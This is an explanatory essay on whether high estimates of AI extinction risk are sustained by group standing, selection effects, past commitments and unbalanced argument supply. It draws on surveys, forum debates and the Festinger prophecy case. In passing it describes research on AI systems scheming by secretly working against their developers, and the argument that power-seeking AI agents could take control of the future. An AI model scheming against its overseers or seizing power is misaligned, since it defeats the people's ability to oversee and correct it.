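# Motivated Pessimism About AI: Do Social Incentives Sustain Belief in AI Doom?

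## What does it mean to call AI pessimism motivated?

Many people who study or build artificial intelligence think there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without control over its own future. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give for AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. Pessimists have a high p(doom) compared with other informed people, and optimists have a low one.

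Some critics dispute the pessimists' arguments, for example about whether engineers could keep control of a system more capable than themselves. Others call the pessimism motivated. They argue that pessimists' high estimates of the risk from AI are sustained by friendships, status, publicity, earlier public statements or an old human readiness to expect the end of the world, and that evidence influences these estimates much less than the pessimists think. A common reply is that anyone looking for motives should start with those who earn money by building AI.

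### How far apart the estimates are

AI Impacts, a research group, has polled AI researchers since 2016. It carried out its newest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and kept 1,580 of the replies for analysis. These researchers put the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, at 18.3% on average, with a median of 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 round. The question specified no time frame.

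Individual answers varied widely around the averages. The political commentator Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers in the same survey answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 25% or more. More recently, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (forecasters with a measured record of accuracy on short-range questions). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that both groups think a major AI-driven harm event is more likely than not by 2050, though such an event would be far less severe than extinction.

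Estimates from named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at above 95%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, a gap of nearly ten thousandfold. But the list gives only percentages, and the people on it may have meant extinction, permanent disempowerment or something broader. Other estimates refer specifically to extinction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, a number he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety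 risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the odds of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Nanda's and Irving's figures are reported without a time frame.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10 to 25%, which newspapers often print next to Hubinger's or Irving's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as describing the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could happen with most people still alive.

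Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions, and some comes from different assumptions about how AI will develop and how governments will respond. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that the estimates are highly sensitive to these assumptions. But a large gap remains even when everyone answers the same question. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an exercise with 22 participants, the concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, so they cannot both be right, even though the two groups had access to much the same evidence. This raises the question of what else influences their estimates, although honest people who start from different assumptions can also disagree this much.

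### Motivated reasoning, and why anyone would want a frightening belief

*The case for motivated reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account, which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer and uses the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer and uses those that seem most likely to lead to it. The goal can affect what she recalls, how she forms a judgment, and how she evaluates what she reads, and she may not notice. For example, a researcher might read two papers in one week. The first describes an AI system cheating on a test, and she finds it plausible and files it away. The second describes a new training method that stops the cheating, and she spends an evening looking for the flaw. Each step would look reasonable to a colleague, but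 she holds the second paper to a stricter standard, which favours a pessimistic conclusion.

Kunda also described a limit on the effect, which is that people need a justification that seems reasonable to them before they can believe what they want. The limit is stricter where there is more evidence, so few people can persuade themselves that they are seven feet tall. There is much less evidence about the chance of AI extinction, because there are no past cases to count. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, told CNN that people who offer such estimates are giving their "gut feeling", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). A clever person can build a respectable case for 2% or for 60%, so what people want to believe can push their estimates in either direction.

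The legal scholar Dan Kahan studied one directional goal, keeping one's place in a group that shares a belief. He calls the result identity-protective cognition. *Motivated reasoning & its cognates*, from his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, explains the mechanism. If a claim contradicts what a group stands for, a member who accepts it may lose her ties to the group. If outsiders accept it, the group's reputation suffers, and her own standing and self-esteem may suffer too. She therefore feels pressure to resist the claim. For a circle that formed around the dangers of AI, the threatening claim would be that the danger is small, and for a start-up where everyone finds such fears silly, that it is large.

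Kahan's evidence comes mostly from American political disputes, and an important part of it concerns people who are good with numbers. If numerical skill simply brought people closer to the truth, numerate people on opposite political sides should agree more than others do. Kahan found them more polarised, and concluded that they use their skill to defend their own side. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024), in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, examine how a motive could produce that pattern. The question matters because a person with no stake will also check a surprising result harder than an expected one. The same uncertainty applies to the researcher with her two papers, who may be protecting her friendships or may have had sound reasons to distrust the second paper before she opened it.

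A person can dread extinction and still get something out of expecting it. A directional goal requires only that someone want to believe a claim, not that they want it to be true. AI pessimism can therefore be motivated even though nobody wants to die and wishful thinking normally makes people too optimistic about their health or prospects.

Believing in AI doom may give a person company, if the people she most admires believe in it too. It may also give her a sense of importance, since few jobs matter more than preventing human extinction. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports the suspicion that AI companies' worst-case scenarios have more to do with validating their own work than with reality. For someone who gave the warning years ago, when colleagues laughed at it, each alarming piece of news also brings some vindication. A person who was already anxious may find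 it a relief to have a reason for the anxiety that other people take seriously. None of these benefits removes the fear, and whether they outweigh it will differ from one person to the next, but they show that someone can want to hold a belief that frightens her.

### Four different accusations

Critics rarely say which accusation they are making. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, said in CityNews' report that doomsday arguments appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking" and tempt the leading AI companies because they help with recruitment. These are two claims that need separate evidence. The first is about how people come to believe in AI doom. The second is about who ends up working at the companies, and perhaps also about whether the companies' executives mean what they say.

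To see the differences, suppose that Ruth, a safety researcher at an AI company, tells a journalist she puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2040 at 40%. A critic calls her estimate motivated.

The critic may mean that Ruth does not believe what she says, and that she would say 1 or 2% in private but gives the larger number in public because it makes her employer's product sound powerful. If so, her private messages would contradict her interviews, her close friends would have heard a different story, and she would probably drop the claim once she had nothing more to gain from it. Employees of the AI companies mostly answer this version of the charge. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing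 stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his post. Hubinger also wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believe it. These statements are weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere person would say the same. Coxon's is somewhat stronger because he had just left the company that the supposed marketing would have helped.

A milder accusation is that Ruth is worried but inflates the number. She believes 15% and says 40% because 15% did not get the journalist's attention. If so, she should give a higher figure on a stage than in an anonymous questionnaire. She could also exaggerate by keeping the number but applying it to a worse outcome. In the study described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts saw a more than 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years under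 business as usual, but "catastrophic" could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Anyone who repeats those percentages as odds of extinction is exaggerating enormously. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers do the opposite, toning down their language for the press and expressing more fear in private. This is one man's account of private conversations, but if he is right, the public numbers from inside the companies are lower than what people there believe.

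Or Ruth may sincerely believe 40% because of what the belief does for her. This is motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, and it is much harder to see from outside than lying, because she would give the same number in her diary, at dinner and in interviews. The signs would be in how she handles evidence over time, for example whether she changes her estimate more after bad news than after equally strong good news. When insiders protest that they are earnest, they answer the charge of lying but not the charge of motivated reasoning, because people who reason this way are earnest too.

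Finally, there may be nothing wrong with Ruth's reasoning. She read the arguments with an open mind and arrived at 40%, so she took a job in AI safety. Her former classmate read the same arguments, arrived at 1%, and went to work on medical imaging. A journalist who visits Ruth's office will find many people with high estimates, even though none of them distorted the evidence. This is a selection effect, a pattern that arises from who joins, stays or gets heard, without anyone changing their mind. To detect it, the journalist would have to find out when Ruth's colleagues formed their views, and who never applied or has since left.

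Selection is the easiest of the four to document. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the talks began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was about 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers AI Impacts polled in 2023. Likely reasons for the gap include self-selection, different question wording, and two years of AI progress between the surveys. The interview with Irving comes from a series by the nonprofit Palisade Research, which approached current and former AI company employees through its own contacts. SMARTmania reports that Palisade concedes its sample is unrepresentative, because those who agreed were mostly people with something they wanted to say and safety team members are overrepresented.

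Even the large surveys are vulnerable to the problem. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he read an earlier round's questions and declined to answer them because many took the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. The researcher who leads the surveys argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its method that misunderstandings have led people to underrate them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, Portfolio notes, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. This may bias the figures in the opposite direction, and nobody knows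 the net effect.

All four accusations can be true of one group at once, and one can lead to another. For example, a group that formed by selection may later become one where it is awkward to disagree.

### Where a motive might come from

Critics point to four sources of motivated pessimism. The first is group standing. In groups where a high estimate marks a person as serious, someone who gives a low one may lose friends, invitations or work. The second is past commitments, since someone who has published a forecast or chosen a career because of one has a lot to lose by retracting it. Some critics also see apocalyptic psychology, an old pattern in which a small group expects the world to end soon and finds meaning in that expectation. The last is attention, which tends to go to whoever gives the most dramatic number.

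Each of these motives has a counterpart among optimists. An engineer's colleagues may treat worry as the mark of an amateur, and an investor who has put a fortune into AI companies has a financial commitment to them. The hope that AI will soon abolish disease and poverty resembles a religious hope, and predictions of miracles also attract attention. Money is another motive, and AI companies can offer a lot of it. When the Palisade interview turned to marketing, Mary Phuong of DeepMind told people to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. In Discover's interview *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Kahan says he turned to group identity because economic interest didn't seem to explain who believes what about climate change or vaccines. He also remarks on how easy it is to see motivated reasoning only in people who disagree with us.

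## Do communities worried about AI reward high risk estimates?

Concern about AI catastrophe developed largely in two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and many of them came to see AI as one of the century's largest dangers. Rationalists try to improve their own reasoning, and many of them write on the forum LessWrong. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues treat the people drawn together by these ideas as one community, with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. She then realises that the community that shaped her decisions also influences how companies and governments think about AI.

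### How a consensus could form without new evidence

Suppose twenty people start a discussion group about AI. Ten put the chance of extinction at 20% or more, and ten put it below 5%. The group exists because of the danger, so the most worried people organise the meetings, and members come to see a high estimate as a sign of taking the problem seriously. Anyone who says 2% has to justify it every time. Six of the doubters eventually leave, because few people give up their evenings for a problem they consider small. The other four stay because their friends are there, but they stop arguing. A newcomer then hears ten people say 20% or more and takes these as independent judgments, although most of the ten learned the arguments from the same few essays. She settles on 25%, which adds an eleventh high estimate for the next newcomer to hear.

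Only the newcomers changed their minds in this story, and they had a decent reason, because agreement among informed people is usually evidence. Their mistake was to count the people who agreed without asking who had left or stopped speaking up. Critics who call the pessimism motivated also need to show that members want to hold a high estimate because their place in the group depends on it.

One superforecaster has argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that rationalists are exposed to such incentives because they are a fairly small group with a strong sense of superiority to outsiders, and a belief in high AI risk seems central to their identity. The forecaster, whose own views had recently moved toward theirs, allowed that rationalists might be an exception because they value changing their minds so highly. Another forum member replied that people who feel good about changing their minds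 do it more often, which tends to bring them closer to the truth. Neither had data on how rationalists treat evidence about AI.

The social ties are easier to document. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which researchers, funders and AI company staff are often friends, housemates or couples, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. One independent researcher told the publication that hiring someone he already knows is much easier because he would have to vet a stranger. A single funder with roots in effective altruism, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly cites a study in which Ahmed and colleagues noted a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a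 risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

In such a field, a person who falls out with the group could lose friends, a home and future employers at once. That gives members a reason to be careful, but we can't infer from it which opinions would get them into trouble. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% may both be welcome, as long as both think the subject is worth devoting a career to.

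### Arguments that nobody writes down

The forecaster Nuño Sempere offers an explanation for inflated risk estimates that doesn't depend on social pressure. He thinks people put much more effort into finding and spreading arguments for AI risk than arguments against it, so even a reader who weighs every argument fairly will end up with too high an estimate. This imbalance could arise because a person who finds a new reason to fear AI has a strong motive to publish it, while a person who concludes that there is little to fear usually goes back to other work.

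A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are ten good arguments for a catastrophe and ten against, all independent and equally strong, so that each one multiplies or divides the odds by 1.5. A reader starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If she reads all twenty, they cancel out and she stays at 10%. Now suppose people have published all ten arguments for catastrophe but only three against. The surplus of seven multiplies her odds by about 17, and she ends up at roughly 65%. She has weighed each argument correctly, and her only error is treating the published arguments as a fair sample.

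A larger search also turns up better arguments. If the strength of arguments follows a bell curve, the best of a hundred will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of ten only about 1.5. The side with more people searching will therefore seem to have the stronger case, even to a reader who compares only the best argument from each side.

The calculation assumes that the seven missing arguments exist. If there are few good reasons to dismiss the danger, we should expect a short list of them. But there is some evidence that the sceptical side has been underdeveloped. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found plenty of criticism in the popular media but hardly any scholarly work that developed it rigorously, and set out to reconstruct and assess the critics' arguments. Pessimists have also done some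 of this work. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* prints selected counterarguments beside the arguments for risk.

AI Impacts also tested such arguments on members of the American public, in what it calls a casual survey. People who saw both the case for risk and counterarguments moved in the opposite direction from people who saw only the case for risk. One of the researchers called this embarrassing for humans, and suspected that the mere existence of a counterargument caused the reversal, whatever its quality. If so, the result is weak evidence about which side is right. But it suggests that a newcomer's conclusion may depend heavily on whether anyone shows her the other side.

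The people who look for arguments often also produce the experimental evidence. Transformer quotes researchers who reviewed studies of AI "scheming", in which a system secretly works against its developers. They found that a small, overlapping set of authors, all from one close community, had written most of the papers claiming such behaviour. They warned that worried researchers may read too much into ambiguous results, but they still wanted people to take the risk seriously and asked for stricter experiments.

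Sempere's other complaint is that the arguments tend to be long chains of imperfect concepts, in which errors are hard to spot. In the first argument on the AI Impacts list, for example, humans build AI agents that pursue goals on their own, and nobody works out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The agents are highly competent and gain power, so AI systems control the future and direct it against human interests. Each step sounds plausible, but the conclusion may not follow if a word like "agent" changes meaning between steps. A program that books flights and fixes software is an agent in the sense that makes the first step likely, but the last step may need an agent that pursues one fixed goal for years against human opposition.

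Small doubts also add up. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 93% chance of holding given the ones before it, the whole argument holds less than half the time, even though a reader checking the steps one by one would accept them all. Pessimists can answer that a catastrophe could happen in several ways, so the failure of one argument doesn't rule it out. The confident view that engineers will find and fix problems in time and that companies will use the fixes also relies on a chain of imperfect concepts. The complaint is therefore a reason to distrust extreme estimates in both directions, and it lowers a pessimist's estimate only if that estimate depends mainly on one long argument.

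*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a LessWrong post, reproduces the economist Philip Trammell's account of how such chains affect a group of people. People hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim, and those who find it unconvincing leave. The rest raise objections and hear a second round, after which some leave again. Suppose a thousand people begin, and a fifth of those remaining leave at each of six rounds. About 262 reach the end, and all of them believe the claim. They can truthfully say that everyone who has heard the whole case agrees with it, and that whichever step a particular sceptic rejected, four-fifths of the people who considered it accepted it. Yet if all thousand had heard all six rounds, about three-quarters would have rejected at least one step.

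The process works the same way for true and false claims, so believers can't take much comfort from agreement among the well-informed, and sceptics can't use the process to show that believers are wrong. In a comment under his own post, Noosphere89 relayed an argument from a Twitter user called 1a3orn that a rude leader or an outlandish early claim makes the filter harsher, even if nobody intends it, because critics give up before they reach the later arguments, which then seem unrefuted.

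The LessWrong member Raemon replied that he had held back for years because he could imagine clever people talking him into a false belief. Reading the critics helped persuade him, because they seemed not to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter still limits how much anyone can learn from a debate like this. Raemon also judged the critics after reading a lot from the believers' side, which may make an objection to an early step look like a failure to understand the later ones. But he did read the opposing case, which is the obvious remedy for a one-sided supply of arguments.

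### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor's 2019 essay *The AI Timelines Scam* focuses on incentives, but it is about timelines (predictions of when AI will match human abilities), not p(doom). The two are loosely related, because an earlier arrival leaves less time for safety work. In the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders*, which covered 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk, those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give a higher chance of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

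Taylor argued that predicting powerful AI soon brings in funding, since donors and investors have little reason to hurry over something fifty years away. She also argued that secrecy protects such predictions from scrutiny. Some people with short timelines said they couldn't publish their reasons because explaining how to build powerful AI might help someone build it, so outsiders couldn't check them. She mentioned a survey of technology executives with very short timelines to show that these pressures reached well beyond a small subculture.

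In comments under the essay, readers defended the secrecy. One compared it to the early days of nuclear physics, when a scientist who openly explained why a bomb was feasible would have made one more likely. Another proposed a compromise in which researchers publish their probabilities, say how much of their reasoning they are withholding, and share the rest. Outsiders could then check part of the case and see how much they had to take on trust.

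The most damaging objection was that someone could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. We would find an incentive behind almost any opinion, whether or not it was biased, so finding one isn't evidence of bias. Another reader described pressures that could favor long timelines. Researchers who remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after inflated promises, feared more hype and saw long timelines as the scientifically respectable view. Several of the field's best-known figures, including Hinton and LeCun, had said publicly that human-level AI was far off.

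Taylor replied that she couldn't have written an equally compelling essay for the other side without lying, and that courts hear cases even though a lawyer can argue for anything. She accepted that there was also pressure toward mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines. Her essay didn't measure either pressure, so it can't establish which was stronger. One person she quoted objected that the quotation lacked context, and she added a note linking to his response.

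Other readers disliked the word "scam" because it suggests that people know they are deceiving others, while much of the essay describes pressures that affect honest people. One critic said that Taylor would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was probably biased, like everyone else. Taylor answered that fraud can work the same way whether or not the people involved admit it to themselves, and that it often works because they don't. Even if that is true, accusing someone of lying requires different evidence from accusing them of sincere bias.

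The same critic pointed out that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the commercial motives of technology companies had little bearing on them. Someone else replied that nonprofits and universities sell advice, and that a technology with great promise and great danger is good for business. (Whether the salaries at such nonprofits could explain the belief is a separate question.)

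Six years later, one participant in the discussion admitted to having badly underestimated AI's practical and economic effects. Whatever their incentives, the AI boosters of 2019 were right that most people underrated the technology, even if some of their arguments were bad. That doesn't confirm any particular date or estimate of extinction risk, but a reader who lengthened their timelines in 2019 because of those incentives would have moved in the wrong direction.

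### What happens to members who disagree

During that argument, Taylor's main critic suggested asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable expressing. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports similar surveys. AE Studio, which does alignment research itself (work on making AI systems act in accordance with human values), asked about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers for their own views and then for their guesses about what their community thinks.

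Both groups misjudged their colleagues' views. Effective altruists expected their community to rate AI and other existential risks 4.43 out of 5 as a promising cause, but the average was 3.84. They also predicted that more than 40% would agree that the movement should focus mainly on the long-term future, but only about a quarter did. Alignment researchers mostly did not expect human-level AI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also wrongly believed that their colleagues considered safety research incompatible with work that makes AI more capable.

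We would expect these errors if doubters keep quiet. When people hear mainly from the most worried members, they overestimate how worried the group is, and doubters who think they are alone have another reason to say nothing. The alignment researchers accurately predicted their colleagues' opinions of particular technical research programmes, so they were not simply bad at guessing. But respondents may instead have inferred the community's opinions from its funding, which AE Studio notes follows the priorities that effective altruists wrongly attributed to one another. The sample was also small and consisted of forum readers who chose to take part, and their answers about promising causes are hard to treat as answers about p(doom).

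A commenter on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, who had data from much larger samples of effective altruists, objected that the finding was overstated. In those samples, global poverty came only slightly ahead of AI risk, and the most engaged members favoured causes concerned with the long-term future. That pattern fits the discussion group explanation, in which the worried members stay and run things. It also fits a more flattering explanation, in which people who study the arguments for longer come to find them stronger. Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with a single survey. They would have to follow the same people from when they join, and keep surveying those who leave.

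There are only anecdotes to suggest that these communities punish dissent outright. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a student who became president of Columbia University's effective altruism group writes that people have to give reasons for not prioritising AI safety, but not for prioritising it. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, written by a critic, describes people who predict human-level AI soon as insular, intolerant of disagreement and closed to even gentle criticism. A third forum member says that anyone can propose an idea and get a hearing from important people, but that challenges to two basic premises get a cool reception: that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that systems with very different goals would all seek power and resources.

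The three writers describe different things. Having to justify a minority view is a fairly mild burden, and it is common in groups that share a purpose. A cool reception may also reflect a weak argument, which is hard for the person who made it to judge. None of the three describes losing a job or a grant over a low estimate. Researchers could test for a penalty, for example by showing forum readers two equally careful essays, one arguing for a 2% risk and one for 40%, and comparing the votes.

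These communities also appear to tolerate criticism. Noosphere89 posted Trammell's argument on LessWrong, where many readers hold a belief that it undermines, and the post had a positive score within hours. Ahmed and colleagues list prize competitions among the practices that sustain the community, but a competition can reward either agreement or dissent, depending on what the organisers ask for and who judges the entries.

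Criticism of the 2026 survey of AI safety leaders also got a civil answer. One commenter called the summit an echo chamber whose organisers invite people who mostly share their outlook, give them memos by some of the group's most prominent members, poll them, and present the result as a consensus of leaders in the field. The organiser accepted that the guests leaned toward one outlook, but thought many had probably answered before reading the memos, and said attendees' votes had determined which memos were most prominent. Another participant suggested that a better measure of openness was whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the majority view in each camp. Without knowing the guest list, he guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

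The survey's 59 respondents gave widely varying estimates of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, which doesn't suggest that everyone gave the same approved number. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, and half fell between 14% and 50%. Respondents also leaned slightly toward spending less of the community's effort on the danger of AI systems seizing power, and strongly toward spending more on the danger of people using AI to seize it. This would be strange if alarm about rogue AI were the main route to status, although the critic of the summit pointed out that prominent members had been emphasizing the second danger in their memos. The survey published the figures without names, so they don't show what respondents would say in front of their colleagues.

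The low end of the range is more revealing. Nobody at the summit gave a figure below 5%, whereas a quarter of the AI researchers in the latest AI Impacts poll answered 1% or less to a similar question that specified no timeframe. Selection could explain the lack of lower estimates at the summit even if nobody in the community penalised doubters. Either way, a young researcher who learned the range of reasonable opinion from the attendees would think it started at 5%.

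## Do earlier predictions hold pessimists to their estimates?

Saying in public that AI will probably kill everyone gives a person a reason to keep believing it. She may also have chosen her job and her city because of that estimate, and if she lowered it she would have to explain herself to everyone who remembers it. The commitment effect is the tendency to keep a position because one has already stated it or acted on it. It can influence people who have no group to please, and we expect it to grow stronger as they give up more for the belief.

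### The flood that never came

The classic case comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in the Chicago area, believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. No saucers arrived. Early on the 21st, Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because the group had spread so much light.

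According to the book, the group avoided publicity and recruits before that night, but afterwards it contacted newspapers and looked for converts. Festinger thought that a clash between a belief and the facts is painful, and called this cognitive dissonance. People who have given up a lot for a belief and have fellow believers can ease the pain by keeping the belief and persuading others of it, since every convert makes it seem more credible. One of Martin's followers, the physician Charles Laughead, had just lost his university job for promoting the prophecy. He told Riecken that night that he had given up almost everything and couldn't "afford to doubt."

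Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025, according to Bunk, a history website. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compared them with the book and concluded that its central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the date. Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The book says that none of them printed his letter, but a magazine did in September. The researchers also interpreted similar events differently. Martin spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December, which they described as part of a period of little recruiting. But when she gave an airman a similar explanation on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at the first expected time, they used it to illustrate how hard she was now trying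 to recruit.

The belief didn't last either. Martin soon told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected saucers to pick her up physically, and the group dissolved. Her followers later published 24 volumes of teachings, in which they defended neither the prophecy nor the message that replaced it.

Kelly also found that Riecken had helped cause the events he was there to observe. Members treated him as a spiritual authority and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to come, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, left the house, and begged Laughead to help him with his doubts. Laughead's speech was his reply. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone, and Martin wrote the message about God sparing the world.

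Other researchers had already struggled to repeat the finding. Kelly cites studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses, in which failed predictions didn't produce the expected surge in recruiting and often reduced it. Some scholars of religion still maintain that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that this is a selection effect, because groups that survive are easier to find and study than groups that collapse. Not everyone thinks he has overturned the earlier work, according to The Debrief's news report on his paper, quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025).

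If Kelly is right, the book gives us no good reason to think that a failed prediction makes committed people more fervent. The episode still shows that people can drop a prediction and keep the outlook that led them to it. Kelly accepts that members kept up the belief for a few days, and their outlook lasted much longer. Martin and the Laugheads stopped expecting the flood but went on believing in messages from space, and according to the book the Laugheads waited for another saucer in May 1955, on the word of a different psychic. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because such beliefs were common among UFO enthusiasts and didn't depend on Martin. That is fair if we are asking whether her prophecy survived. Psychologists have tested cognitive dissonance in laboratory experiments too, and Festinger's papers on the Martin group have no bearing on those.

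A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* argued that the psychologists fit the theory better than the group did. On Kelly's account, the psychologists' prediction failed, and they then distorted the evidence and energetically spread the theory. But they might have done the same without any dissonance if they just wanted a successful book.

A p(doom) is much harder to refute than Martin's prediction of a flood. If someone gives a 40% chance of extinction by 2040, her forecast hasn't failed if everyone is alive in 2035, and even survival past 2040 is the outcome she thought more likely. She may therefore never have to explain away an obvious failure, as Martin did, and a commitment to her estimate could influence her for decades.

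### Two ways of being wrong

Pessimists often say they would be relieved to be wrong. Violet Hour, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, believes them but points out that there are two ways to be wrong.

Suppose that Ruth, the safety researcher with the 40% estimate, learns in 2032 that engineers have stumbled on a simple and reliable way to control very capable systems. Nobody could have foreseen it, and her estimate was reasonable given what people knew, so she can celebrate with everyone else. Now suppose instead that a colleague shows her that the argument she has relied on for ten years uses the word "goal" in two different senses. The news about the world is just as good, but she also learns that she missed an error a careful thinker would have caught on first reading.

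If Ruth prides herself on thinking carefully, only the second discovery threatens that pride. Violet Hour adds that good news may also mean that a person's projects were less worthwhile, or her community less effective, than she thought. As long as Ruth keeps her high estimate, she avoids learning any of this, so even a frightening belief can be convenient. According to another comment in the thread, some pessimists have also tied their reputation or career to the belief.

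If this is right, we should expect such a person to welcome good news about the technology but resist criticism of her arguments. Violet Hour bases this on experience, not data, and doesn't claim that pessimists reason worse than others, since there are also plenty of incentives to be optimistic. The idea would also be hard to test, because people can have good reasons to resist criticism, most commonly that it is bad criticism.

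### Yudkowsky's forecasting record

Eliezer Yudkowsky is the obvious test case because he has made public predictions about dangerous technology since the 1990s. He co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and his blog posts about human reasoning led to the creation of LessWrong. He would have more to lose than almost anyone if someone showed that he had reasoned badly about AI.

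In 2022, after Yudkowsky wrote that humanity could only hope to "die with dignity", the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed his earlier predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. In 1999, when about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he apparently thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers with modest computers having some deep insights and writing an AI that would improve itself and take over. One of his reasons was that a human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, which suggested that the recipe for a mind could be short. Since then, progress has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data, which Hanson had accused him of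 underrating.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked out bad predictions by Yudkowsky and that a fuller survey would look better. He also noted that Hanson had praised a project that now looks like a dead end. One alignment researcher replied in the comments that people with better records have mostly avoided making big claims, and that a mixed record comes with doing original work, though he still thought Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident. Garfinkel answered that someone can be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually reliable probabilities.

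This record is better evidence of overconfidence than of commitment, because Yudkowsky has dropped the nanotechnology forecast and the plan to build an AI by 2010. Garfinkel's last complaint is more relevant. He writes that Yudkowsky has disowned his work from before 2003, but that his published account of that period mostly explains why he took so long to become alarmed about AI, not why he expected powerful technology so soon or trusted his own insights so much. Defenders answer that he has disavowed these early views many times. Still, if Garfinkel describes the account correctly, Yudkowsky has admitted to faulty reasoning, which Violet Hour considers the harder admission, but the fault was that he hadn't worried enough. That is much easier for a pessimist to admit than having worried too much.

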